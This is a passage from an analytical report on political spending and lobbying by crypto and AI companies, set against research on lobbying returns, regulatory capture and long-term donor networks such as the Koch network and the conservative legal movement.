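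Super PAC spending in safe seats may still buy gratitude. Even legislators who can't lose tend to welcome the help, although the political consultants who advised Alexander struggled to explain why. One suggestion was that long-serving politicians never quite believe their seats are safe. A super PAC's win rate doesn't show whether this gratitude affects how they vote on AI or crypto bills.

Combining crypto and AI spending distorts dollar totals in a different way from race counts. In the first 12 competitive general-election races with a result, the side backed by the two industries lost nine, and White counted $74.7 million spent on losers and $28.3 million on winners. About $64 million of the losing money went to Ohio. Without that race, only about $11 million backed losers, though the industries' side still lost eight of the other 11 races. Nearly half of the winning money went to Nebraska,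 another crypto race. The combined totals therefore mostly reflect Fairshake's spending in those two races and show almost nothing about AI money, whose biggest general-election loss was less than a tenth of the amount lost in Ohio.

### Allowing for the swing to the Democrats

The losing candidates on whom the crypto and AI industries each spent the most in November were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost almost every close race. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and the governorships of Ohio and Texas (Gioino, 2026, *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*). A candidate backed by crypto or AI money could have lost because of the swing toward Democrats even if the advertisements worked.

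One check is to compare these groups with super PACs that had nothing to do with technology. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates how much of each group's general-election money backed winners:

| Super PAC | Purpose | Spending in decided races | Share that backed winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | Elect Republican senators | $345.1 million | 3% |
| CLF | Elect Republican House members | $221.5 million | 4% |
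| Defend American Jobs | Fairshake's Republican arm | $72.5 million | 22% |
| HMP | Elect Democratic House members | $275.8 million | 91% |
| WinSenate | Elect Democratic senators | $281.5 million | 100% |

Crypto's Republican arm did better than the Republican Party's own main super PACs, probably because of Nebraska. Party, rather than the quality of their advertisements, explains most of the 25-fold difference between Democratic and Republican groups in the table, and probably most of crypto's losses in November as well. Voters' anger at data centres may have added to the swing, particularly in South Carolina, but one Senate race isn't enough to separate its effect from that of party.

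Anyone who blames the 2026 defeats on a national swing has to discount the 2024 victories too. Brown lost in 2024, when Ohio voted for Trump by a wide margin, and won in 2026, when the country turned against Trump's party. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars both times. A national swing explains both results more simply than the idea that crypto money was powerful in 2024 and powerless two years later.

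Primaries are a better test of the spending's effect because swings between parties don't affect them. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, of which $30.8 million (64%) backed winners. Across all groups, 54% of outside money in primaries backed the eventual nominee, according to PaidForPolitics. That is a modest advantage, and it could come as easily from choosing candidates well as from persuading voters. In Illinois, the crypto and AI groups mostly ran advertisements about fighting Trump, but their spending itself became an issue, Fortune reported. Stratton won the Senate primary, and two House candidates also won after crypto groups spent more than $2 million against each of them.

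Alexander's prediction therefore failed in its strong form, because AI money did not dominate the 2026 elections. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A weaker version of the prediction might still be true. Legislators who won easily may have kept quiet about AI after seeing the $8 million spent against Bores, and election results would not show this. But White argues that a fund like Fairshake gets its power from legislators' fear, and Brown's return has given them less reason to be afraid.

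### How rival spending cancels out

Economists often describe contests like the one over Bores with a formula that Gordon Tullock, who had asked why there was so little money in politics, introduced in 1980. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side's chance of winning is

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The number r measures how strongly the result depends on money. At r = 0, money makes no difference and each side has an even chance. At r = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a side that outspends its rival two to one has a 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, chance. At r = 0.1, the same advantage gives only a 52% chance, because 2^0.1 is about 1.07 and 1.07/(1.07 + 1) is about 0.52.

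| Spending advantage | Chance of winning if r = 1 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 76% | 56% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 91% | 61% |

In this formula, the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' spending, so if both double their budgets, the donors spend more without changing the odds. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million opposing him. Under the formula, the odds would have been the same if they had spent $1.5 million and $810,000.

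The formula also makes Eth's argument about diminishing returns more precise. A network with half its rival's budget has a 33% chance of winning if r = 1, but a 48% chance if r = 0.1. The less elections respond to money, the less a smaller fund needs to spend to neutralise a larger one. But a low r is discouraging for both sets of donors, because it also means that the larger fund gains little from its extra spending.

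Nobody knows r for congressional elections. The small effects of general-election advertising suggest a low value, though it may be higher in primaries. Raw results are a poor guide to r because donors prefer likely winners. In 2026 the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate general-election races, or 69%, which alone would suggest a high r, but only 44% of general-election outside money backed the winner.

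Tullock's formula also shows how much rivals would rationally waste. Suppose a favourable AI law is worth V dollars to one side and stopping it is worth the same to the other. When both spend x, one more dollar raises a side's chance of winning by r/(4x). Each side keeps spending until that extra chance is worth one dollar, which happens at x = rV/4. If V is $10 billion, each side spends $2.5 billion at r = 1 and $250 million at r = 0.1. Either way, their odds are even, as they would be if both had agreed to spend the same small sum.

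Real candidates don't start with equal chances. An underdog might have a 20% chance of winning if both sides spent the same. Outspending the favourite two to one would raise that to 33% if r = 1, but only to 21% if r = 0.1. With a low r, even crypto's $64 million could have done little for a Republican in Ohio once the national mood had turned against the party. The formula also covers only two candidates, so it leaves out a third such as Lasher, who won while the two AI networks were spending more than $20 million on Bores.

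## What lobbying buys and how long it takes

A company whose candidates lose an election can still try to influence the winners through lobbyists, who mostly supply information. Rules adopted in 2007 effectively ban lobbyists from giving members of Congress gifts and dinners, as Hillier notes, so they instead write briefings for congressional staff, suggest narrower definitions of technical terms, and sometimes draft whole bills. They also tell their clients which members are sympathetic and which companies are working against them.

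Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained why in a 2006 paper, *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. A member of the House can employ no more than 18 permanent staff to cover every subject before Congress. A lobbyist who supplies research, wording and a count of likely votes lets a friendly member get more done on the client's issue. If lobbying works mainly this way, it is worth little to a company with no allies in Congress, however much the company pays.

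In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that suggestions from Citigroup, a large bank, appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen a rule on derivatives trading. Few voters had heard of the rule, and the bill stalled in the Senate. In December 2014, about 19 months after the report, Congress put the change into a spending bill that it had to pass to keep the government open.

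Companies also pay for lobbyists' contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by an average of 24%. The lobbyists knew as much about policy and procedure as before, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection. But the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which suggests that most of their value came from something other than that connection. An AI company can hire people who have both contacts and experience. According to Hillier, 73% of Meta's 89 in-house lobbyists used to work on Capitol Hill.

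### Hiring takes weeks, but laws take years

A company can sign a contract with a lobbying firm within days. More than 100 organisations hired AI lobbyists for the first time in the first quarter of 2026, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). A large permanent operation takes longer to build. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, its first year, and first spent more than $1 million in a quarter in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

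Congress is much slower. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not passed by the end has to start again in the next one. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) covers 538 energy policies that members proposed in 2007 and 2008. Congress enacted 45 of them, or 8.4%, and more than 70% never got out of committee. A lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that legislators are less willing to pass sweeping laws in a midterm year, because passing one could give the other party a victory.

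Companies may get smaller benefits sooner. *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009) reports that US companies that lobby more in one year pay lower tax rates in the next. The size of the estimated effect is hard to believe, since it implies that a typical company could cut its tax rate by at least 10 percentage points by spending 20% more on lobbying. Companies may also lobby more when they already expect a tax break. A one-year lag is still plausible for a favour that only a few officials need to approve.

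### Why some studies find huge returns and others almost none

The most quoted estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a tax holiday. In the early 2000s many US companies kept profits in foreign subsidiaries because they would have owed up to 35% in tax on bringing the money home. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let them bring it back at a tax rate of about 5% for a limited time. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used audited tax disclosures to estimate that companies that lobbied saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million on lobbying in 2003 and 2004 and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

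Stephen Mazza told the newspaper that the estimate was, if anything, too low, because it included all the companies' tax lobbying in those years and not just their work on this law. But it is also much too high in another way, because it attributes the entire saving to lobbying, when the holiday might have passed anyway. If lobbying raised the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, each dollar bought an expected gain of $22, or $2.20 if it raised the chance by only 1 point. The companies were also lucky that Congress needed to pass a corporate tax bill that year to replace an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal, and the holiday went into that bill.

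Mazza and colleagues studied a single campaign that succeeded. University earmarks, which are lines in a spending bill that give money to a named recipient, allow a better test because many universities want them and only some lobby. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, compared universities with and without a local member on the congressional committees that write spending bills. Their estimates changed a lot between drafts. The 2002 draft put the return per dollar spent on lobbying at $11 to $17 for universities with a senator on the Senate committee, $20 to $36 for those with a representative on the House committee, and about zero for the rest. A later version found gains of more than $4.50 with a representative on a committee and $1.56 without one, according to Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

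In both versions of the study, lobbying pays much better when the university has a well-placed ally, as Hall and Deardorff's account predicts. Both versions probably overstate the return. Kang points out that the study ignores competition between universities for the same money and assumes that a university that doesn't lobby gets no earmarks.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed lobbyists, chose 98 issues at random from those the lobbyists were working on, and followed each one from 1999 to 2002. This avoided the problem of studying only winners. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues. Money and staff were only weakly related to which side won, while the side defending existing policy had a strong advantage. Money may still matter, because well-funded campaigns tend to attract well-funded opponents, and existing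 policy may already favour the groups that spent most in the past.

Kang's study shows that lobbying can be worth the money even when its effect is tiny. On average, all the lobbying on an energy policy changed its chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. If nobody else lobbied, a group would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to the group, so a 1.2-point change was worth about $6 million, twice the $3 million cost. Kang estimates the average return at 137% to 152%, which is far below 22,000% but better than most investments.

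That return depends on the assumption that each group spends until an extra dollar no longer pays for itself. Kang used it to estimate how much companies spent on each policy, which lobbying reports do not show. That assumption made lobbying likely to look profitable in the results. Kang's estimates also leave out any influence on which policies members propose. Kang (2015) warned in a blog post that banning lobbying might change a good deal even though the measured effects are small, because the mere presence of powerful groups may keep some ideas off the agenda.

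The studies conflict less than they appear to. Research on the tax holiday and earmarks measured what companies and universities received, while Baumgartner's team and Kang examined whether lobbying changed the outcome. Lobbying pays best for a narrow favour that Congress can add to a bill it has to pass. A broad change costs more because, as Peltzman argued, the people who would pay for it oppose it more strongly. Kang found that opposing lobbyists cancelled out 20% of the direct effect of lobbying even on energy policies, most of which the public never heard about.

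### Why it is easier to stop a law than to pass one

In 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions, but it died in the Senate. A study by emLab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and an economist in Chicago found that companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively per dollar than those that expected to gain. Lobbying by both sides together cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, and each extra dollar had less effect as either side spent more. The effect is far larger than Kang's average because a lot of money was at stake in this one bill and companies concentrated their spending on it.

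The number of steps in lawmaking helps explain the opponents' advantage. Suppose a bill must pass six stages, such as committees, floor votes and the president's signature, with an 80% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8^6, or about 26%. If opponents cut the chance at one stage to 40%, the overall chance halves to 13%. If supporters instead guarantee passage at one stage, it rises only to 33%.

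Lobbying against a new law also benefits a company sooner than lobbying for one, because every month of delay helps, whereas a law the company wants brings it nothing until it passes.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

The table lists federal lobbying totals for four companies. The figures come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Tech Oversight's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

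| Company | All of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | About $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the table shows about $4.4 million, so POGO's third-quarter total is not comparable with the table's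 earlier columns. By POGO's count, the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

These are small sums for such companies. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about 2 cents on federal lobbying for every $100 of revenue. It could have paid for a hundred times as much, so something other than money must limit its lobbying. One limit is the number of officials worth lobbying. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI already employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). A company whose revenue doubles can hire more lobbyists, but they will compete for the same officials' time.

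AI companies also face organised opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. A songwriters' and publishers' society paid more to registered lobbyists than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. The totals in the table cover every subject a company lobbies on but exclude lobbying of state governments, which have passed some of the most important AI rules.

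### The attempt to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies had lobbied for such a ban. Eight of them spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the first half of that year, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The clause was short and sat inside a bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass, so the method resembled the one that had worked for Citigroup and for the tax holiday.

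The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause on 1 July 2025. The clause was so broad that it drew opposition from many groups. State attorneys general and governors of both parties wanted to keep their powers, child-safety groups wanted to keep state protections, and musicians feared losing a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. But the ban had more support than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the senator who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and the result was clear.

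Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to get a similar ban into the annual defence bill, another bill that Congress always passes. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. The industry got part of what it wanted from one official less than six months after losing in the Senate, although technology investors close to Trump may deserve more credit than registered lobbyists.

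An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In July 2026, more than a year after the House vote, AI super PACs were still spending on elections to block state rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

Most bills in Congress fail, so the failure of an AI bill is not enough to show that the industry's lobbying worked. Members had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress by October 2026, according to POGO. In the Congress that Kang studied, only 4.1% of all bills and joint resolutions became law. At that rate, only about four of the 99 would become law even if no AI company employed a lobbyist.

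### State and European rules: weaker and later, but not stopped

In California, opponents of an AI safety bill delayed regulation by a year, and the law that followed was milder. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

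New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, Alex Bores's AI safety bill, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul signed about a week after Trump issued his order threatening states that had such laws.

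In both states, companies and their allies ended up with weaker rules but failed to prevent a law. How much their lobbying contributed is uncertain. Several prominent California Democrats in Congress had opposed SB 1047, and a governor may want to keep a growing industry in the state even without lobbying. The results still fit the research. Opponents were most successful when a single official could block a bill, and the rules that survived were mostly ones the largest developers could follow at little cost.

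The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from 2024. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies sent a letter asking for a two-year pause. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, publicly refused. In November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Negotiators for the European Parliament and member governments reached a deal on the delay in May 2026, ten months after the letter.

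Lobbying was only one cause of the delay. The technical standards companies needed to comply were running late, and the US government was pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules. The delay did not cover the rules for developers of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which had started to apply in August 2025. The largest AI laboratories therefore gained less from it than companies that build or use high-risk systems.

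Government departments' decisions give mixed evidence of what lobbying achieves. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Nvidia spent seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, and describes the reversal of the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China as one of the rewards for big spenders. But Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, and that June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to Anthropic's models going offline. Nvidia's chief executive also had direct access to Trump, which lobbying reports do not show. Companies in trouble with the government have a reason to lobby more, so high spending can indicate weak influence.

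### Do companies that ask for regulation want safety or an advantage?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI company could benefit from weak rules, or from strict ones that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that laws written for a specific technology are especially likely to protect established companies, because regulators lack expertise and turn to those companies for guidance. It proposes relying instead on general laws against fraud and harm.

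Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. The interviews record what the experts suspect and can't show how often companies use these methods.

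A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looks for regulatory capture in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than companies did in comments of the same length. The opposite would be expected if companies dominated regulators by flooding them with technical material.

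This is good evidence against one form of capture, but companies may not need citations to influence rules. Tran and colleagues measured what commenters sent, not whether agencies followed it, and a company can also make its case in a private meeting. They also cite earlier findings that businesses have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. However, a study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a company's comment mainly to protect itself in court.

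The dispute over motives centres on Anthropic, which has called for stricter rules and funded groups that campaign for them. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused it in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Lewis, a former US diplomat, as saying that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

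SB 53 is a useful test of this accusation. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models, so it does little to keep out small start-ups. But Anthropic already published a safety plan, so a law that made its main competitors do the same added little to its own work. Anthropic's support for the bill is consistent both with wanting competitors to be safer and with wanting to remove a competitive disadvantage.

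OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license powerful AI models. The following month, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Henshall (2024) reports a wider pattern in which companies welcome regulation in public but argue for permissive or voluntary rules in private. This suggests that much of the industry cared more about avoiding strict rules than about using them against competitors.

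Both motives can be present at once. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists were sincere even though the bootleggers profited. An AI company may include people with either motive, and some with both.

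In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down AI development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If competition is pushing companies to take dangerous risks, an agreement may be the only way for any of them to slow down without falling behind, but it could also protect their profits from newer rivals. The agreement's terms would matter more than the companies' motives, particularly whether it covered only the most dangerous work, how soon it ended, and whether someone outside the industry could enforce it.

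## Long-term donors and personal ties to leaders

Lobbyists and super PACs mostly try to influence people who already hold office or soon will. Some rich donors work more slowly, paying for the think tanks, lawyers and campaign staff that future officials will rely on. Others give a large sum to one leader and hope for a favour or a job within months.

### The Koch network

Charles and David Koch, the brothers who ran the industrial company Koch Industries, began as major backers of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opened in 1977. David ran for vice president as a Libertarian in 1980, but the party won few votes. The brothers then turned to funding a research centre at George Mason University and, in 1984, an advocacy group that pressed for lower taxes and lighter regulation.

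The Koch network became much larger after 2003, according to *The Koch Effect* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, 2016). That year, 13 people attended the first of the Kochs' twice-yearly seminars for rich donors. Later seminars drew more than 400, and in 2014 the guests pledged almost $300 million. In 2004 the brothers founded Americans for Prosperity, which lobbies, advertises and organises volunteers during and between elections. It had paid directors in 19 states by the end of 2007 and in 34 by 2015.

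*When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2022) describes the network as centrally controlled, whereas members of its nearest liberal equivalent, the Democracy Alliance, spread their money across many separate groups. Americans for Prosperity also hired people who knew the Republican Party from inside. In the 15 states where it started, two-thirds of its directors had worked for Republican campaigns or officeholders, and nearly a third later took such jobs.

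In November 2014 Andrew Ogles ran a campaign that helped Republicans win a huge majority in Tennessee's legislature. A few months later, as the group's new state director, he used canvassers and radio advertisements to press some of the same legislators to oppose the Republican governor's plan to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people. Hospitals and the state Chamber of Commerce supported the plan, but it soon failed. The network could defeat it within months because it had spent a decade building the organisation.

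The network's effect on policy nationwide is harder to measure. In 2011, 12 of the 29 states with a paid director passed laws restricting public-sector unions, compared with 3 of the other 22 (counting Washington, D.C.). After allowing for party control, union membership and unemployment, Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez estimate that having a director raised the chance of such a law by 28 percentage points. But Americans for Prosperity chose where to hire directors and closed its offices in several liberal states, so some of the gap may reflect where it expected to win. Business groups also wanted these laws.

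The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreigners buy American goods, is a better test because big business supported the bank. Cato called for an end to such subsidies in 1980, but Congress kept renewing the bank. Koch groups campaigned against it directly from 2013, and in mid-2015 Congress let its lending powers lapse. Business lobbyists got them restored that December by adding the renewal to a transport bill. The bank still could not approve large loans until 2019, because the Senate had not confirmed enough board members. After 35 years of opposition, the network had weakened the bank for about four years.

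The Koch network could not choose the Republican Party's leader. The Kochs declined to back Donald Trump in 2016, and their political organisation supported Nikki Haley against him in the 2024 primaries. Trump won both nominations and imposed tariffs that the network opposed, though he signed the kind of tax cut it had long wanted.

### The conservative legal movement

In 1982 a group funded by five conservative foundations gave $15,000 for a law students' conference at Yale, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Birth of the Federalist Society*. The organisers went on to found the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. In 2016 one of its leaders, Leonard Leo, helped Trump draw up a list of possible Supreme Court justices. Trump appointed three justices between 2017 and 2020, and in June 2022 all three voted to overturn the constitutional right to abortion.

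Donors to the conservative legal movement were paying for people who could later use an opportunity. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, concludes from the standard history of the movement that changing the law takes trained advocates, public-interest law firms and sympathetic judges, as well as voters or interest groups who want the change. A student who joined the Federalist Society in 1982 would have needed decades to become a plausible Supreme Court justice, and no donation could have shortened that time by much.

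Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* describes trial and error rather than a grand strategy. Henry Manne, a law professor, failed to build lasting conservative programmes at two universities before succeeding at George Mason. The John M. Olin Foundation, one of the movement's main funders, paid for programmes in law and economics at leading law schools. The subject flourished, but moderate liberals came to dominate it. Olin died in 1982, and his foundation closed in 2005, before the movement's largest victories.

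Those victories depended on luck as well as money. Trump won in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, and he filled three Supreme Court seats in a single term, one of which had been vacant since before the election. Without either piece of luck, the same donations would have achieved much less.

The evidence is stronger for the two-week economics courses that Manne ran for federal judges from 1976. Companies and conservative foundations funded the courses, and almost half of all federal judges attended. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after the course and found that judges who had attended ruled more conservatively in economic cases and decided against regulators more often. This part of the movement had an effect quickly because its students were already judges.

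### Whose preferences become policy

If donors have shaped parties and courts for decades, we might expect policy to follow the wishes of the rich. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in 2014 with 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. Support among people at the 90th income percentile and among interest groups, especially business groups, helped predict which changes happened. Once they accounted for both, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. A change had an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45% chance when four in five did.

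But the two income groups usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the rich got their way on 98 and the middle on 87. The rich did have an advantage in changing policy, as 37% of the proposals that only they favoured passed, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

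Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that getting the policies one wants because richer people happen to agree is different from having influence. The difference matters if the interests of richer and less wealthy people later diverge.

Gilens's earlier work studied only policies on which the income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this restriction can hide poorer people's influence through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each subset of the data disappears when the subsets are combined.

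Suppose that, among policies the rich like more than the poor do, 35% pass when 30% of the poor approve and 45% pass when 50% approve. Among policies the rich like less than the poor do, 25% pass when 50% of the poor approve and 35% pass when 70% approve. In both groups, policies pass more often when more of the poor approve. But if an analyst combines the groups, with equal numbers from each at 50% approval, 35% pass at all three approval levels, and the poor seem to have no influence.

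The example also shows why the criticism does not rule out outsized influence by the rich. When half of the poor approve, a policy the rich like more passes 45% of the time, and one they like less passes 25% of the time. The blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026) raises a similar objection with Enns, who replies that any such advantage would work through a completely different mechanism.

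For AI fortunes, the larger problem is that these data do not cover billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes is about what two public school teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. It is also unclear whether donations explain the advantage of the affluent. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) found a small gap across European countries too, and campaign finance rules did not explain the differences between countries, according to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*.

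### Elon Musk and Donald Trump

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gained a government role about six months after he began funding Trump's campaign. He lost the president's favour less than five months later. *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (Isenstadt, 2026) is the table's source for the later reconciliation. *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026) and *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) are its sources for the totals.

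| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Musk endorses Trump and starts funding his own super PAC, America PAC |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins, after Musk spends more than $291 million on him and other Republicans |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump creates the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk leads |
| 30 May 2025 | Musk leaves the government |
| 5 June 2025 | The two men fall out in public, and Tesla's shares drop 14% in a day |
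| 4 July 2025 | Trump signs a tax and spending law that Musk had fought |
| December 2025 | Musk is giving to Republicans again |
| July 2026 | Musk revives America PAC for the midterms |
| 3 November 2026 | Republicans lose Congress, after Musk gives at least $445 million |

Money alone did not get Musk his government job. He also campaigned in person, owned the social network X and offered to cut spending, which Trump already wanted to do. Timothy Mellon, a banking heir who gave $150 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2024, took no government post.

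For a few months the role gave Musk more power than any lobbyist has. His team helped dismantle the US Agency for International Development, which ran most American foreign aid, and the agency stayed closed after he left. But Musk could not stop the July law, which ended a tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars such as Teslas. During the quarrel Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts, despite Musk's donations. The government's reliance on SpaceX's rockets protected him. Officials reviewed the company's contracts and concluded that the military and NASA needed most of them, *The Wall Street Journal* reported.

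The 2026 defeats leave Musk's influence uncertain. He put more than $200 million into Texas, where Republicans lost races for the Senate and governor. Cameron sees Musk's political power declining, and *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) reports that the losses have frayed his alliance with Trump. But an expert quoted in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) argues that a donor who loses can still set the agenda. Republicans relied on America PAC to turn out their voters in Texas, and a party that relies on one donor for turnout has a reason to listen to him even after a defeat.

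### Gifts from other AI executives

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund, as did Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. The gifts cannot have caused this, because Trump had promised in December 2023 to revoke the order, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024.

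In September 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Trump signed his order against state AI laws three months later. He had already called for a single national standard that July, so the idea did not come from the donation, though the donation may have made him more eager to act on it.

Nvidia's case is harder to interpret. In early April 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club that reportedly cost $1 million a head. NPR reported that the White House then dropped a plan to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but within a week Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted them after all. The administration lifted the restriction in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By July Huang had met Trump again and argued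 that the ban helped Chinese chipmakers, so the reversal may owe more to access and argument than to any payment.

Leaders can also reward supporters with honours, which are easy to give. On 8 October 2026 Trump gave national science honours to Musk, Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and other technology leaders (Neal, 2026, *Musk’s Jaw-Dropping Secret Scramble to Save Trump Exposed*). The recipients' achievements could justify a medal without any donation, and a medal does not change policy.

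### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and was worth about $26 billion on paper by late 2021. He gave roughly $5 million to help Biden in 2020 and about $40 million in disclosed donations for the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats. He later said he had given a similar amount to Republicans through dark money. His fortune also brought him access to government, and within about three years of founding FTX he had testified to Congress and met senior regulators.

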